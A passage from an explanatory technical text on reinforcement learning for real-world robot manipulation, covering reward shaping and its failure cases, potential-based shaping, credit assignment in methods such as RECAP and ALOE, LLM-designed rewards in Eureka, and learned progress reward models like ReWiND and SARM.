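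The tasks included inserting a memory card into a computer, flipping an object in a pan and fitting a timing belt with two arms. The trained policies succeeded in every test, usually 100 per task, after 1 to 2.5 hours of training for most tasks and six hours for the belt. Policies that imitated a similar amount of human data had an average success rate of 49.7% and were slower, averaging 9.6 seconds per attempt compared with 5.4.

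Without human demonstrations or corrections, the success rate was zero on all three tasks the team checked. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it was 100% for flipping the object, 48% for the memory card and zero for fitting a panel to a car dashboard. Corrections show the robot how to recover from its own mistakes, whereas extra demonstrations show it how to do the task properly.

The trained policies finished most of these tasks in under ten seconds, and folding a shirt takes far longer. According to *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), methods of this kind can train a simple gripper within hours, but a hand with 16 independently moving joints requires substantially more training. HIL-SERL also needs a person to make corrections throughout training. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to automate those corrections.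 *ReF-HIL* (2026), which tackles long tasks with soft objects, keeps the person and tries to learn more from each correction.

### Paying for partial progress

A shaped reward adds points for intermediate steps, so the policy can learn before it first succeeds. Popov and colleagues gave 0.125 at each time step when the fingers were near the first brick, 0.25 when the brick was off the table and 1 when the bricks were stacked. With only the points for grasping and stacking, the arm slowly learned to grasp. Adding the points for reaching made it learn faster, but it still didn't stack the bricks. It learned the whole task when the team added scores that rose smoothly as the fingers approached the first brick and as that brick approached the second. The finished policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

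Earlier versions of this reward went wrong in several ways. In one, the arm flipped the brick instead of lifting it. The program had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, and flipping it presumably raised that point far enough to earn the reward. In another, the arm learned a grip that earned the grasping reward but was unsuitable for stacking.

In a third case, the arm held the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. With 50 steps left, for example, holding the brick earns 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 points. If an attempt to stack succeeds 10% of the time and otherwise drops the brick, it earns an average of at most 0.1 × 50 = 5 points. The policy does better by holding on until its chance of stacking exceeds 25%, but it can't improve that chance without trying to stack.

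Penalties can also discourage practice. Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced their sparse reward with several formulas based on the box's distance from its target, but no policy trained on them solved any of the three tasks. In some runs, the policy learned not to touch the box at all, because a clumsy push often moves the box the wrong way and scores worse than doing nothing.

In the best-known failure, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a policy for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The policy rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near the starting point, collecting reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a simplified version in which each move earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move in the right direction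 earns an extra 3. One move forward and one back then earn (−1 + 3) + (−1) = +1, so the policy can earn unlimited reward by moving back and forth without ever reaching the goal.

### Potential-based shaping

The slides explain a repair from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The builder gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states closer to success. Each move then earns the extra reward

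γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1. A reward one step later counts γ times as much, a reward two steps later γ² times as much, and so on.

In the bicycle example, suppose γ is 1 and each place has a potential 3 higher than the one before it. Moving forward one place then adds 3 to the reward, and moving back subtracts 3. These cancel over the round trip, so the total is −2, the original reward for the two moves.

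The same cancellation happens on any path. Over three moves from state s₀ to state s₃, the extra reward is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with the second bracket, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels with the third, and so on, leaving only the terms for the first and last states. If the builder sets the potential to zero whenever an attempt ends, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the robot did in between. Every policy's expected score from that starting point changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

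For the shirt, the potential might be 0 for a heap, 3 for a flat shirt, 6 for a half-folded one and 0 once the attempt is over. With γ = 1, a successful attempt gets +3 for flattening, +3 for the first fold and −6 at the end, on top of the usual reward for success. These extra points add up to zero, but the robot gets the first 3 as soon as the shirt is flat, long before the attempt is judged. Flattening the shirt, crumpling it and flattening it again earns 3 − 3 + 3 = 3, the same as flattening it once.

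A builder can easily forget to score an attempt as zero when it runs out of time. If the attempt keeps its 6 points, the builder is rewarding half-folded shirts, and a policy that often ruins the second fold may score higher by stopping after the first.

### What the theorem does not promise

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward. If that reward has a flaw, such as measuring the wrong point on a brick, the best policy will still exploit it.

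The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Klassen notes that the ideal potential for a state is the reward that the best policy would still earn from there, because learning would then be easy. But a builder who knew those values would have largely solved the task already, so in practice the potential is a guess. For a grid world where each move succeeds 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues estimated the remaining steps as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that number as the potential.

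A bad guess about which states are good can mislead the learner for a while. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that for several algorithms, adding these rewards produces the same updates as starting the learner with value estimates based on the potential. Where those estimates are wrong, the learner has to correct them through experience. Errors in a potential calculated from camera images can therefore slow learning or send it in the wrong direction at first, but the damage is limited because they still cancel over a complete attempt.

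*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any other kind of extra reward may change which policy is best, unless the builder knows more about the task. Popov and colleagues' final reward was of this other kind and still taught the arm to stack. A builder who adds such bonuses should check whether the robot can collect one repeatedly, and whether it must give up one to earn the next.

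### Charging for time

Another common reward gives no points for progress. It subtracts 1 for every step and a large penalty, C, for failure, and gives 0 for success. This encourages speed, and going round in circles always loses points. *ALOE* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this reward to train real robots on four tasks, including folding laundry.

The penalty for failure, C, has to be larger than the number of steps in the slowest success worth having. Suppose C is 2,000. Ignoring discounting, a robot that folds a shirt in 1,500 steps scores about −1,500, and one that takes 3,000 steps scores about −3,000. A robot that fails at step 100 scores −2,100, which is better than the slower success. With no penalty, it would score better than almost every success. Yang and colleagues set C to the average length of an attempt at each task, which seems too small by this reasoning.

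With the discount factor of 0.99, the calculation changes. Even an endless series of −1s adds up to only −100, so failing now, with a penalty of 2,000, is much worse than carrying on. But a failure 500 steps away, or about 17 seconds on these robots, subtracts only about 13 points from the value of the current action. The reward therefore does little to directly discourage a poor grip that ruins the fold a minute later. It is worth calculating a few such totals with the actual discount factor before training.

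### A folding reward, clause by clause

In Yang and colleagues' laundry task, a two-armed robot takes a garment out of a basket, spreads it flat and folds it. The garments vary in size and come in six colours. The reward is 0 if the clothes are "neatly folded", −1 for each step before that, and −C for any of the failures below.

| Failure | What the clause prevents | What it might wrongly punish |
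|---|---|---|
| The gripper closes on nothing or picks up several layers | Wasted movements and tangled lifts | A miss that the robot corrects at once, or a later fold that has to move several layers together |
| The robot shakes the clothes repeatedly | Endless shaking that never leads to a fold | A second shake that a tangled shirt needs |
| It starts folding before the garment is flat | Creases and sleeves trapped inside a tidy outline | A good method that flattens and folds in one movement |
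| It collides with the table | Damage to the robot or the table | A light touch while sliding a finger under the cloth |
| It flattens the garment again during folding | Undoing and repeating the same fold | Repairing a fold that went wrong |
| It runs past 10,000 steps, about five and a half minutes | Attempts that never finish | A slow success that is nearly complete |

Some of these clauses are too vague for two people to apply in the same way. "Repeatedly" could mean two shakes or ten. The rule about several layers makes sense while the robot is spreading out the garment, but once a shirt is folded in half, the next fold involves at least two layers. "Neatly" is the hardest word to define, and the reward doesn't define it, so a person has to judge.

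The clauses describe a preferred way of folding as well as a good result. This gives the policy more information than judging only the finished shirt would, and it can rule out habits that would damage clothes. But it may also prevent the policy from discovering a better method. The rule against flattening again is probably the most questionable, because the per-step penalty already accounts for the time a repair takes. A large extra penalty may teach the robot to finish a bad fold instead of fixing it.

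The policy still learned to recover, completing the task 92.3% of the time when the team disturbed the garment during folding. One likely reason is that operators often took over after a mistake and finished the job, so the training data included repairs. A policy trained by imitation on successful data alone did almost as well, at 88.5%, so little of this success was due to the reward.

In the main test of 60 attempts, the policy folded the laundry successfully 58.7% of the time. The initial policy, trained only on demonstrations, succeeded 15% of the time, and the one that imitated successful data succeeded 43% of the time. Another method, which trained a value function on the outcomes of attempts, reached 52.2%. Each result has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the difference between 58.7% and 52.2% is too small to show which method is better. Yang and colleagues did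 not train with individual clauses removed, so the results also don't show which clauses helped.

### Reward code written by language models

Designing a shaped reward usually takes many attempts. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were suboptimal. Eureka uses a language model, GPT-4, to design the rewards instead.

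The program gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the parts of the source code that define what the simulator can measure. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, and the program trains a policy with each one. A separate fitness function, such as the share of successful attempts, scores the policies. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, along with a record of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. Each search runs for five rounds, and the team ran five searches for each task.

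A record of each reward term gives GPT-4 more information than the final score does. If the points for rotating an object rise during training while those for holding it stay flat, GPT-4 can change only the term for holding.

The team tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks that came with rewards written by experts. According to the abstract, Eureka outperformed the experts on 83% of the tasks, but that figure seems to include ties. In the detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in the other, which is 24 of 29, or 83%. Eureka also helped a simulated hand learn to spin a pen, which the team describes as a first.

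An example in the paper shows why someone should still read the code. The reward is for turning an object with a robot hand, and an early version added the distance between the fingertips and the object to the total, which rewards the hand for staying away. A later version corrected this but introduced a flawed "angular velocity penalty" for spinning the object faster than 0.5. The penalty subtracts about 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 but almost nothing at 1.5, so above the limit the hand loses less reward by spinning the object faster. The search keeps whichever reward produces the highest fitness, without checking whether each term does what its name suggests.

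Ma and colleagues also show that GPT-4 can start from a human-written reward or revise its own after written feedback on how the robot moves. Such feedback is useful when people can see a fault that the fitness function doesn't measure.

Eureka needs both a simulator and a fitness function. One search trains 80 policies, which is practical in a fast simulator. On a real robot, at HIL-SERL's usual 1 to 2.5 hours per policy, the search would take 80 to 200 hours with a person supervising. GPT-4 also needs a fitness function that measures success before it can design a better reward. For shirt folding, someone would still have to write a program to tell a neat fold from a poor one.

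## Assigning credit when the verdict comes minutes later

A robot that sends its motors 50 commands a second sends 9,000 in a three-minute attempt to fold a shirt. If the only reward is a person's verdict on the finished fold, all 9,000 commands share one label. Giving them all the same credit, as GRPO does with the tokens of a reply, would discourage a good first fold if a sleeve slipped at the end. It would also reinforce a poor grip whenever the robot recovered from it. These errors average out over enough attempts, but a real robot can't make millions of attempts.

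Credit assignment is the task of working out which actions caused a result. *π∗0.6* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence's announcement of a model of that name, gives an example from making espresso. The robot picks up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, at the wrong angle and later struggles to fit it into the machine. The mistake was the grip, so changing only the last few movements would not fix the cause.

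### How a value function can find an early mistake

A value function predicts the final result from the current situation, so its output can drop after a mistake, long before the attempt ends. Suppose values run from −1 for failure to 0 for success, and a robot that has just gripped the portafilter has a value of −0.3 if it is certain to succeed, because finishing the task still takes time. If a straight grip leads to success 90% of the time, its value is 0.9 × (−0.3) + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.37. If a crooked grip leads to success only half the time, its value is −0.65, which is 0.28 lower, so training can discourage that movement directly.

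This works only if the model's inputs show the difference and the recordings contain enough attempts of both kinds. In *DistAL*, O'Mahoney and Havoutis (2026) argue that value functions trained on success and failure mostly learn how far along a task looks, so a shaky grasp and a secure one can get the same value. In one of their tasks, which involved the lid of a pen, failures came from correct grasps that later slipped. None of the five methods they tried for predicting failure from single moments did much better than chance.

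### RECAP, step by step

Physical Intelligence trained π∗0.6 with a method called RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". Amin, Aniceto and colleagues described it in a preprint, *π∗0.6* (2025), and published a revised version at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems (2026). π∗0.6 is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements.

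The team first trained the policy and the value function on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations covering many tasks and robots. They then fine-tuned the policy on demonstrations of one task, such as folding laundry. Each round of RECAP then has five steps.

1. The robot attempts the task many times, and a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. In some attempts, an operator takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
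3. The team trains the value function on all the data collected for the task so far.
4. The value function supplies an advantage for each action.
5. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with a tag that marks the better-than-expected actions.

The new policy then runs on the robot for another round. Both models restart from their pre-trained versions each time, which the team found helped avoid drift.

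The reward is a penalty for each step, like the one Yang and colleagues used for laundry, so in a successful attempt the total still to come is minus the number of steps remaining. The team divides this total by the length of the task's longest episode, which keeps values for both short and long tasks between −1 and 0.

RECAP doesn't discount later rewards, so a failure minutes later counts in full. The training target for each camera frame is what happened in the rest of that attempt. Amin and colleagues say more sophisticated estimates could be better, but they found this one simple and reliable.

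The value function outputs a probability for each of 201 bins, which represent possible values. Suppose half of the attempts from some situation succeed after 600 more steps, out of a maximum of 2,000, and the other half fail. The model can put half of its probability near −0.3, for the successes, and half near −1, for the failures. RECAP then uses the average, −0.65, as the value.

The team also plotted how the value changed during individual attempts. In one laundry attempt, the robot's left arm swung up and crumpled a shirt it had already folded. The plot showed this as a mistake, even though the robot recovered and the attempt succeeded. A single label for the whole attempt would have given the swing the same credit as everything else the robot did.

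### Working out an advantage

When training on the robot's attempts, RECAP looks 50 steps ahead, or one second:

advantage = rewards over the next 50 steps + value after them − value before them.

Suppose the longest episode is 2,000 steps and the value rises from −0.30 to −0.25 over 50 steps. Each step subtracts 1/2,000, so the 50 steps subtract 0.025. The value rose by 0.05, so the advantage is 0.05 − 0.025 = +0.025.

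The value function's estimate of the steps remaining fell from 600 to 500. The robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, so it saved 50. If the value had risen only to −0.275, the robot would have progressed as fast as expected and the advantage would be zero. If the value had stayed at −0.30, the advantage would be −0.025. An action that makes failure more likely also lowers the value, so it gets a negative advantage however quickly the robot performs it.

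RECAP looks 50 steps ahead, but it also accounts for later consequences because the second value includes them. This makes the advantage depend on the difference between two predictions, and an error of 0.025 in either one would be enough to cancel it in this example.

### Training on good and bad actions

In advantage conditioning, the policy receives the tag as ordinary text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and learns to produce the recorded movements that go with it. Bad actions stay in the training data as examples of the negative tag. When the robot is working, its instruction always includes the positive tag. The robot doesn't need the value function at that stage, so the method adds no delay.

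For example, suppose 80% of the recordings show a crooked grip and 20% a straight one. If 25% of the crooked grips and 90% of the straight ones earned the positive tag, then positively tagged crooked grips make up 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 of all the recordings, and positively tagged straight ones 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. A policy that learns these proportions uses the straight grip 0.18/0.38, or 47%, of the time when given the positive tag, up from 20%. Another round would start from that improved policy.

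The builder can also strengthen the tag's effect without more training. The policy learns without any tag 30% of the time, so it can generate movements with or without one, and the builder can exaggerate the difference between the two. In the example, increasing the exponent that controls this effect from 1 to 2 raises the chance of a straight grip to 76%. Amin and colleagues use 1 by default because high settings can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

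They adjust the threshold for a positive tag instead. In most tasks, about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts gets a positive tag. For T-shirts and shorts, where demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy, the team cut this to about 10% to favour the fastest progress. Human corrections always get a positive tag, whatever the value function predicts. This makes sense when the operator rescues a bad situation, but the policy also learns any hesitation or clumsiness in the rescue.

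PPO and advantage-weighted regression (AWR), two more familiar methods, suit this kind of policy less well. PPO requires the probability that the policy assigned to each action, but π∗0.6 generates movements by gradually reshaping random noise, which gives no convenient formula for that probability. AWR copies actions with high advantages more strongly than the rest, so it makes little use of bad data. When the team trained with PPO and AWR on the same laundry data, both fell far short of RECAP's throughput, the number of successes per hour. AWR reached a reasonable success rate, but its policy was slow.

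### Laundry, boxes and espresso

The experiments used two-armed robots with simple grippers and three cameras. People judged each attempt against several quality criteria, and the team combined these judgments into one success label. The main baseline was the policy after fine-tuning on demonstrations but before any practice on the robot.

| Task and time limit | Practice attempts | Result after practice |
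|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts, 200 seconds | 300 without help in each of two rounds | Success above 90% after one round; throughput up 50% after two |
| Varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt, 500 seconds | 450 without help, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Double espresso, 200 seconds | 414 without help, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved; success above 90% |
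| Folding, labelling and stacking a box, 600 seconds | 600 without help and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | About 90% success at both folding and labelling; throughput doubled in the second round |

Throughput depends on both speed and reliability. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time completes about 32 folds an hour if each attempt takes 100 seconds, and 54 if each takes 60, so throughput could rise on T-shirts and shorts even though the success rate was already near its maximum. For boxes, throughput fell after the first round and improved in the second, so one bad round doesn't prove the method has failed.

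The varied laundry task covered 11 kinds of clothing, but the team measured success on the button-up shirt because it was among the hardest. It was the only task in the table with a final success rate below 90%. According to the announcement, practice more than doubled both the success rate and the throughput for espresso. The success rate claim doesn't fit the paper, where the espresso policy halved its failures and ended above 90%, so it must have started above 80%, which is too high to double.

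The robot also made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These runs show that the system can keep working for hours, but they had no baseline, so they don't show how much RECAP improved it.

O'Mahoney and Havoutis ran a much smaller independent test. They trained a different policy in simulation with a RECAP-style reward, and its average success rate rose from 75.1% to 77.2%. The effect varied by condition, with success rising from 41.5% to 61.9% when the camera moved but falling from 77.8% to 64.0% when the objects were in a different layout. The small average gain doesn't contradict the original system's results, because that system had far more pre-training and practiced repeatedly on real robots. It does suggest that the method alone may not produce gains as large as the original system's.

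Their own method, DistAL, replaces the constant cost per step with a measure of how unusual the camera image looks compared with the training data. This raised the average to 78.4%. The measure can detect an odd situation immediately, but it may also penalise an unfamiliar way of recovering from a mistake, so they kept the large penalty for failure.

### Removing one fault with a stricter label

Amin and colleagues also tested whether RECAP could correct a specific folding error. They laid an orange T-shirt flat in a position from which the demonstration-trained policy often folded it incorrectly. An attempt now counted as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up within 200 seconds. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time.

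People labelled any fold with the collar facing down as a failure. The reward formula stayed the same, and nobody had to write a program to find the collar. From these labels, the value function could learn which earlier movements tended to leave the collar facing down. A builder can enforce a local standard, such as a shop's preferred fold, in the same way if people can judge it consistently.

The test used one shirt and one starting position, so it doesn't show that the policy would get the collar right on other clothes. It is also unclear how much the policy learned from its own attempts. According to the main text, all the practice was autonomous, but the preprint's appendix lists about 1,000 autonomous attempts and 658 with human corrections for this experiment. If the team used those corrections, some of the improvement may have come from imitating people.

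### What people still had to do

People provided the demonstrations, labelled the attempts, made corrections and reset the scene. Operators corrected the robot in about two-fifths of the practice attempts for varied laundry and boxes, and in half of those for espresso. Only the rounds for T-shirts and shorts used no corrections, and they still required up to 600 resets and 600 labels. If each attempt ran to the 200-second limit, 600 attempts would take 33 hours of robot time, which the team spread over four robots.

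The four tasks in the table needed about 1,000 practice attempts each on average, in line with the count in *VLA-Precision* (2026), a paper on faster robot training. A round of fine-tuning also took about 200 hours (range 20 to 520) of computing on an H100, a high-end processor.

Amin and colleagues call their approach to exploration relatively naive. The robot finds new methods only through random variation in its movements or through human corrections. If neither produces a better way to fold a sleeve, the robot can't learn one from the value function.

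### ALOE's estimates for single actions

Corrections can also make the value function overestimate the policy. Suppose a sleeve slips out of the gripper and operators rescue nine out of ten such attempts, although the policy could rescue only two on its own. A value function trained on the recorded outcomes will rate the slip as almost harmless. Yang and colleagues object that RECAP-style values reflect what a mixture of people and old policies achieved instead of what the current policy can do.

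Their method, ALOE, estimates the value of taking a particular action in a particular situation. Each action is a chunk of 50 commands, or about 1.7 seconds of movement. The training target is

rewards during the chunk + discounted value of the chunk the current policy would choose next.

Using a prediction in place of the rest of the recording is called bootstrapping. It lets ALOE combine experience from separate recordings. One recording might show the robot flattening a shirt before an operator stops it, while another starts with a flat shirt and ends in a good fold. ALOE can use the second recording to estimate the value of the flattening in the first.

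Grouping commands into chunks makes it easier to pass the verdict back through an attempt. With single commands, information from the end of a 1,500-step attempt has to pass through 1,500 predictions to reach the start, but with chunks of 50 it passes through only 30. In a phone-packing test, switching from single commands to chunks of 50 raised throughput from 52.9 to 83.3 tasks an hour and the success rate from 70% to 85%.

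Bootstrapping can also spread errors, because when the model overrates an action, it also overrates the actions leading to it. ALOE therefore trains at least two value models and uses the lowest estimate. In a sorting task with unfamiliar objects, using the lower of two estimates gave a 70% success rate, compared with 45% when averaging them.

The team ran 60 trials of each final policy. In addition to the laundry task, they tested three others.

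| Training method | Packing a phone | Sorting products | Assembling a phone kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations only | 5.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Imitating successful data | 43.3% | 82.0% | 55.0% |
| AWR, with values for situations | 65.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| The team's version of RECAP | not tested | not tested | 70.0% |
| ALOE | 80.0% | 87.0% | 95.0% |

ALOE's 25-point lead over RECAP in assembly is too large to be explained by chance, but the differences between the last three methods on sorting could be due to chance. The comparison used the team's own version of RECAP, built on an older model that lacked the original's pre-training with advantage tags, so it doesn't show that ALOE would beat the system behind π∗0.6. AWR also scored higher than RECAP here but much lower in Amin and colleagues' experiment, so it remains unclear when advantage tags work better than weighting.

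In laundry folding, removing the action from ALOE's value estimate lowered the success rate from 58.7% to 50.3%. Replacing bootstrapping with recorded outcomes lowered it further, to 45.0%. Each figure is uncertain by several points, but the direction of the changes supports the team's explanation. ALOE's predictions also correlated more strongly with the results of the current policy's attempts (0.96) than the simpler value function's did (0.76).

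ALOE may nevertheless be worse at connecting a bad grip with a failure a minute later, because its discount factor shrinks such a distant penalty almost to zero, whereas RECAP counts it in full. ALOE partly avoids this problem by ending an attempt as soon as the robot makes certain mistakes, such as closing the gripper on nothing. Someone has to notice and label those mistakes, so shortening the delay requires more supervision. In the assembly task, human corrections fell from 81.2% of the recorded frames to 6.0% as training progressed, but people still supervised and reset the robot.

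### Practising only the difficult part

Another way to reduce the delay is to practise a shorter part of the task. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), also from Physical Intelligence, does this for short, precise movements such as aligning a screwdriver with a tiny screw. The method leaves the large VLA unchanged and trains a small network to compress the VLA's internal data into one vector, the RL token. Two other small networks then learn from that vector, one to propose changes to the VLA's next movement and the other to estimate whether those changes will help.

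The reward is again a person's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training penalises large departures from the VLA's suggestion, much as a KL penalty keeps a chatbot near its reference model. The team sometimes hides the suggestion during training so that the small policy doesn't merely copy it.

The method raised the success rate on a difficult screw-insertion task from 20% to 65% and, across four tasks, made the hardest part up to three times faster. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that the trained policy plugged in an Ethernet cable in a median of 66 steps, compared with 146 for a human operator controlling the robot and 228 for the original VLA. Training took two hours, of which 15 minutes was actual practice and the rest was resets and other overhead.

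At 50 commands a second, 66 steps last 1.3 seconds, so the verdict comes almost immediately after the action that caused it. This makes credit assignment much easier if the mistake happens during the part being practised. If the robot has already gripped the portafilter at the wrong angle, practising the insertion can at best teach it to cope with a bad grip. A builder could use RECAP to improve a whole folding routine and then use RL tokens to improve one awkward movement, such as picking up a single layer of cloth, but none of these experiments tested that combination.

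### When the label itself is wrong

All these methods spread a verdict over earlier actions, and none of them can detect a wrong verdict. In a 200-second attempt at 50 steps a second, one wrong verdict gives the value function up to 10,000 wrong training targets.

Random labeling mistakes mainly weaken the signal, as they do with a noisy verifier. If people mislabel 10% of successes and 10% of failures in the portafilter example, the gap between the two grips' measured success rates shrinks from 40 points to 32, but the straight grip still looks better.

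A labeller's consistent mistakes can reverse the ranking of two options. Suppose a sleeve is trapped inside a half-folded shirt. The robot can finish in 400 steps and leave the sleeve there, or free it first and finish in 700. With values scaled by a maximum of 2,000 steps, the quick option is worth −1 if the labeller correctly marks it as a failure, and the careful one is worth −0.35. If the labeller can't see the sleeve and accepts both folds, the quick option's value rises to −0.20. The value function will then correctly predict the labels, but the policy will learn to leave the sleeve trapped because that takes 300 fewer steps.

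More practice would strengthen this habit, and a better value function would identify the shortcut more reliably. The builder has to check the verdicts separately, for example by having a second person unfold and inspect a sample of the shirts marked as successes. Replaying some failed attempts can also show whether the value falls when the mistake happens. If it falls only at the end, the labels may be right, but the value function hasn't identified the cause.

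## Learned models that judge a robot's success and progress

RECAP needed a person to judge every attempt. A model that uses the robot's camera images could do some of this judging, and could also score an attempt while the robot is still working. A success detector estimates whether the task is finished, and a progress model estimates how far the robot has got, usually as a number from 0 to 1. RECAP's value function is similar to a progress model, but it learns from labelled attempts at the same task, whereas most progress models are meant for tasks with few or no labels.

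### Why progress is harder to judge than success

One clear photograph may be enough to show that a shirt is folded. In their July 2026 survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues explain that progress also depends on what happened earlier. If a robot has to fold two shirts from a basket, a crumpled shirt on the table could mean that the robot has just started or that it is halfway through. The instruction matters too, because a flat shirt is the end of "spread out the shirt" but an early stage of "fold the shirt".

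A builder has to decide how much of the robot's attempt to show the model. A single image is quick to process but ambiguous, and a video of the attempt so far removes some of the ambiguity. A video of the whole attempt gives the most evidence but comes too late to guide the robot during that attempt.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a vision-language model, which takes images or video along with text, to predict one of three things from a video of an attempt: success or failure, progress on a continuous scale, or progress from 1 to 5. On three simulated tasks, policies trained on either progress score learned nearly as fast as policies trained on the simulator's true success signal, but policies trained on the predicted success label did much worse. One possible reason is that misjudging a near miss makes the reward wrong by its full range on a pass-or-fail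 scale, but by only one level on the 1-to-5 scale.

### Asking a general model

The easiest approach is to use a ready-made vision-language model. GVL (Generative Value Learning) gives the model the frames of a video in shuffled order and prompts it to estimate how far along the task is in each one. Shuffling stops the model from simply giving later frames higher numbers.

*TOPReward* (2026) reads a probability instead of a written answer. The program shows the model the video so far, adds a statement that it shows a robot completing the named task, and asks whether the statement is true. The reward is

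ln P("True" | video so far, instruction).

If the probability of "True" rises from 2% to 50% as the robot works, the reward rises from −3.9 to −0.7. A written answer would give only "True" or "False". The wording around the question can affect the results. The paper suggests that the chat format required by Google's Gemini interface partly explains that model's weaker results.

Neither method needs training, but both did poorly in an outside test. For *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) collected 976 recordings at three institutions that none of the compared models had trained on. They checked whether each model ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task in the right order. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 for a perfect order, 0 for no relation and −1 for a reversed order. GVL scored 0.19 and TOPReward 0.13, while the team's own model, Robometer, scored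 0.64. The test used GPT-5 mini for GVL and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for TOPReward, so both methods might do better with stronger models.

### Learning from the order of frames

In a recording of a successful demonstration, later frames are usually closer to the goal. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses this to label progress without human annotation. Frame t of a video with T frames gets a progress of t/T, and the model learns to predict that number from the instruction and the frames so far. *ReWiND* also pairs videos with the wrong instructions and sets the target to zero, so the model can't learn to predict progress from the video alone.

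A progress model trained only on successful attempts has no examples of progress falling. Rewind augmentation creates simulated failures by playing part of a successful video backwards. For example, it might play the first 60 frames of a 100-frame video and then the last 20 of those in reverse, so the target progress rises to 0.60 and falls back to 0.40. If the robot was grasping a cup at frame 60, the reversed part looks as if it dropped the cup.

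The model could also estimate progress by counting frames, so ReWiND marks the position of only the first frame in the sequence. Marking every frame raised the correlation between the model's estimates and time from 0.79 to 0.85 on new successful demonstrations. But it made the model worse at ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts by policies, and the correlation with the true order fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Removing rewind augmentation lowered this ranking correlation to 0.56, while the correlation with time on the training demonstrations stayed at 1.00.

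ReWiND's rewards raised the success rate on eight new simulated tasks to 79%. The best alternative, the Video-Language Critic (VLC), which learns to score later frames higher than earlier ones, reached about 40%. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised the average success rate from 12% to 68% over five tasks, including folding a towel. Practice didn't help when the policy began by confidently doing the wrong task.

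The policy receives its estimated progress as a reward at every step, and a bonus when a person confirms success and ends the attempt. The bonus has to be large enough that the robot gains more by finishing than by stalling. Without discounting, holding a nearly folded shirt at an estimated progress of 0.9 for 100 steps earns 90 points, so a smaller bonus would reward the robot for not finishing. Popov and colleagues' grasping reward had this problem.

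### The same shirt with different labels

Suppose two people flatten the same shirt, one in 20 seconds and the other in 60, and each then takes 60 seconds to fold it. If progress is labeled by elapsed time, the flat shirt gets 20/80 = 0.25 in the first video and 60/120 = 0.50 in the second. A model trained on both labels for the same flat shirt can do no better than predict a value in between. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that flat shirts in real folding data can get labels anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

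SARM (stage-aware reward modelling) replaces the clock with labelled stages. People watch each demonstration and mark where every stage starts and ends. A program then calculates the average share of time that each stage takes across all the demonstrations. In the larger of the team's two datasets, the shares were:

| Stage | Share of time | Progress at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Take the shirt from the pile | 5% | 0.05 |
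| Move it to the centre | 5% | 0.10 |
| Flatten it | 25% | 0.35 |
| Fold it | 55% | 0.90 |
| Put it in the corner | 10% | 1.00 |

The label for a frame is

progress at the end of the previous stage + this stage's share × fraction of this stage completed.

The flat shirt now gets 0.35 in both videos, and a frame halfway through flattening gets 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.225. One network predicts the stage, and a second uses that prediction to estimate how much of the stage is complete. Both networks take as input the first image of the attempt and eight more taken a second apart.

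Within a stage, the labels still depend only on elapsed time. If the slower person spent 40 of the 60 seconds struggling with a tangled sleeve, those frames would be labeled as steady progress. The fixed list of stages also covers only one way of folding, and the team discarded any demonstration that didn't contain the whole sequence.

### The T-shirt results

Chen and colleagues tested SARM on 36 attempts by a real robot, 12 each of successes, partial successes and failures. They also measured SARM's error on demonstrations held back from training.

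| Model | Successes recognised | Partial successes recognised | Failures recognised | Error on demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLC | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |
| ReWiND | 12 | 8 | 7 | 0.019 |
| SARM without rewind | 12 | 9 | 9 | 0.008 |
| SARM | 12 | 11 | 12 | 0.009 |

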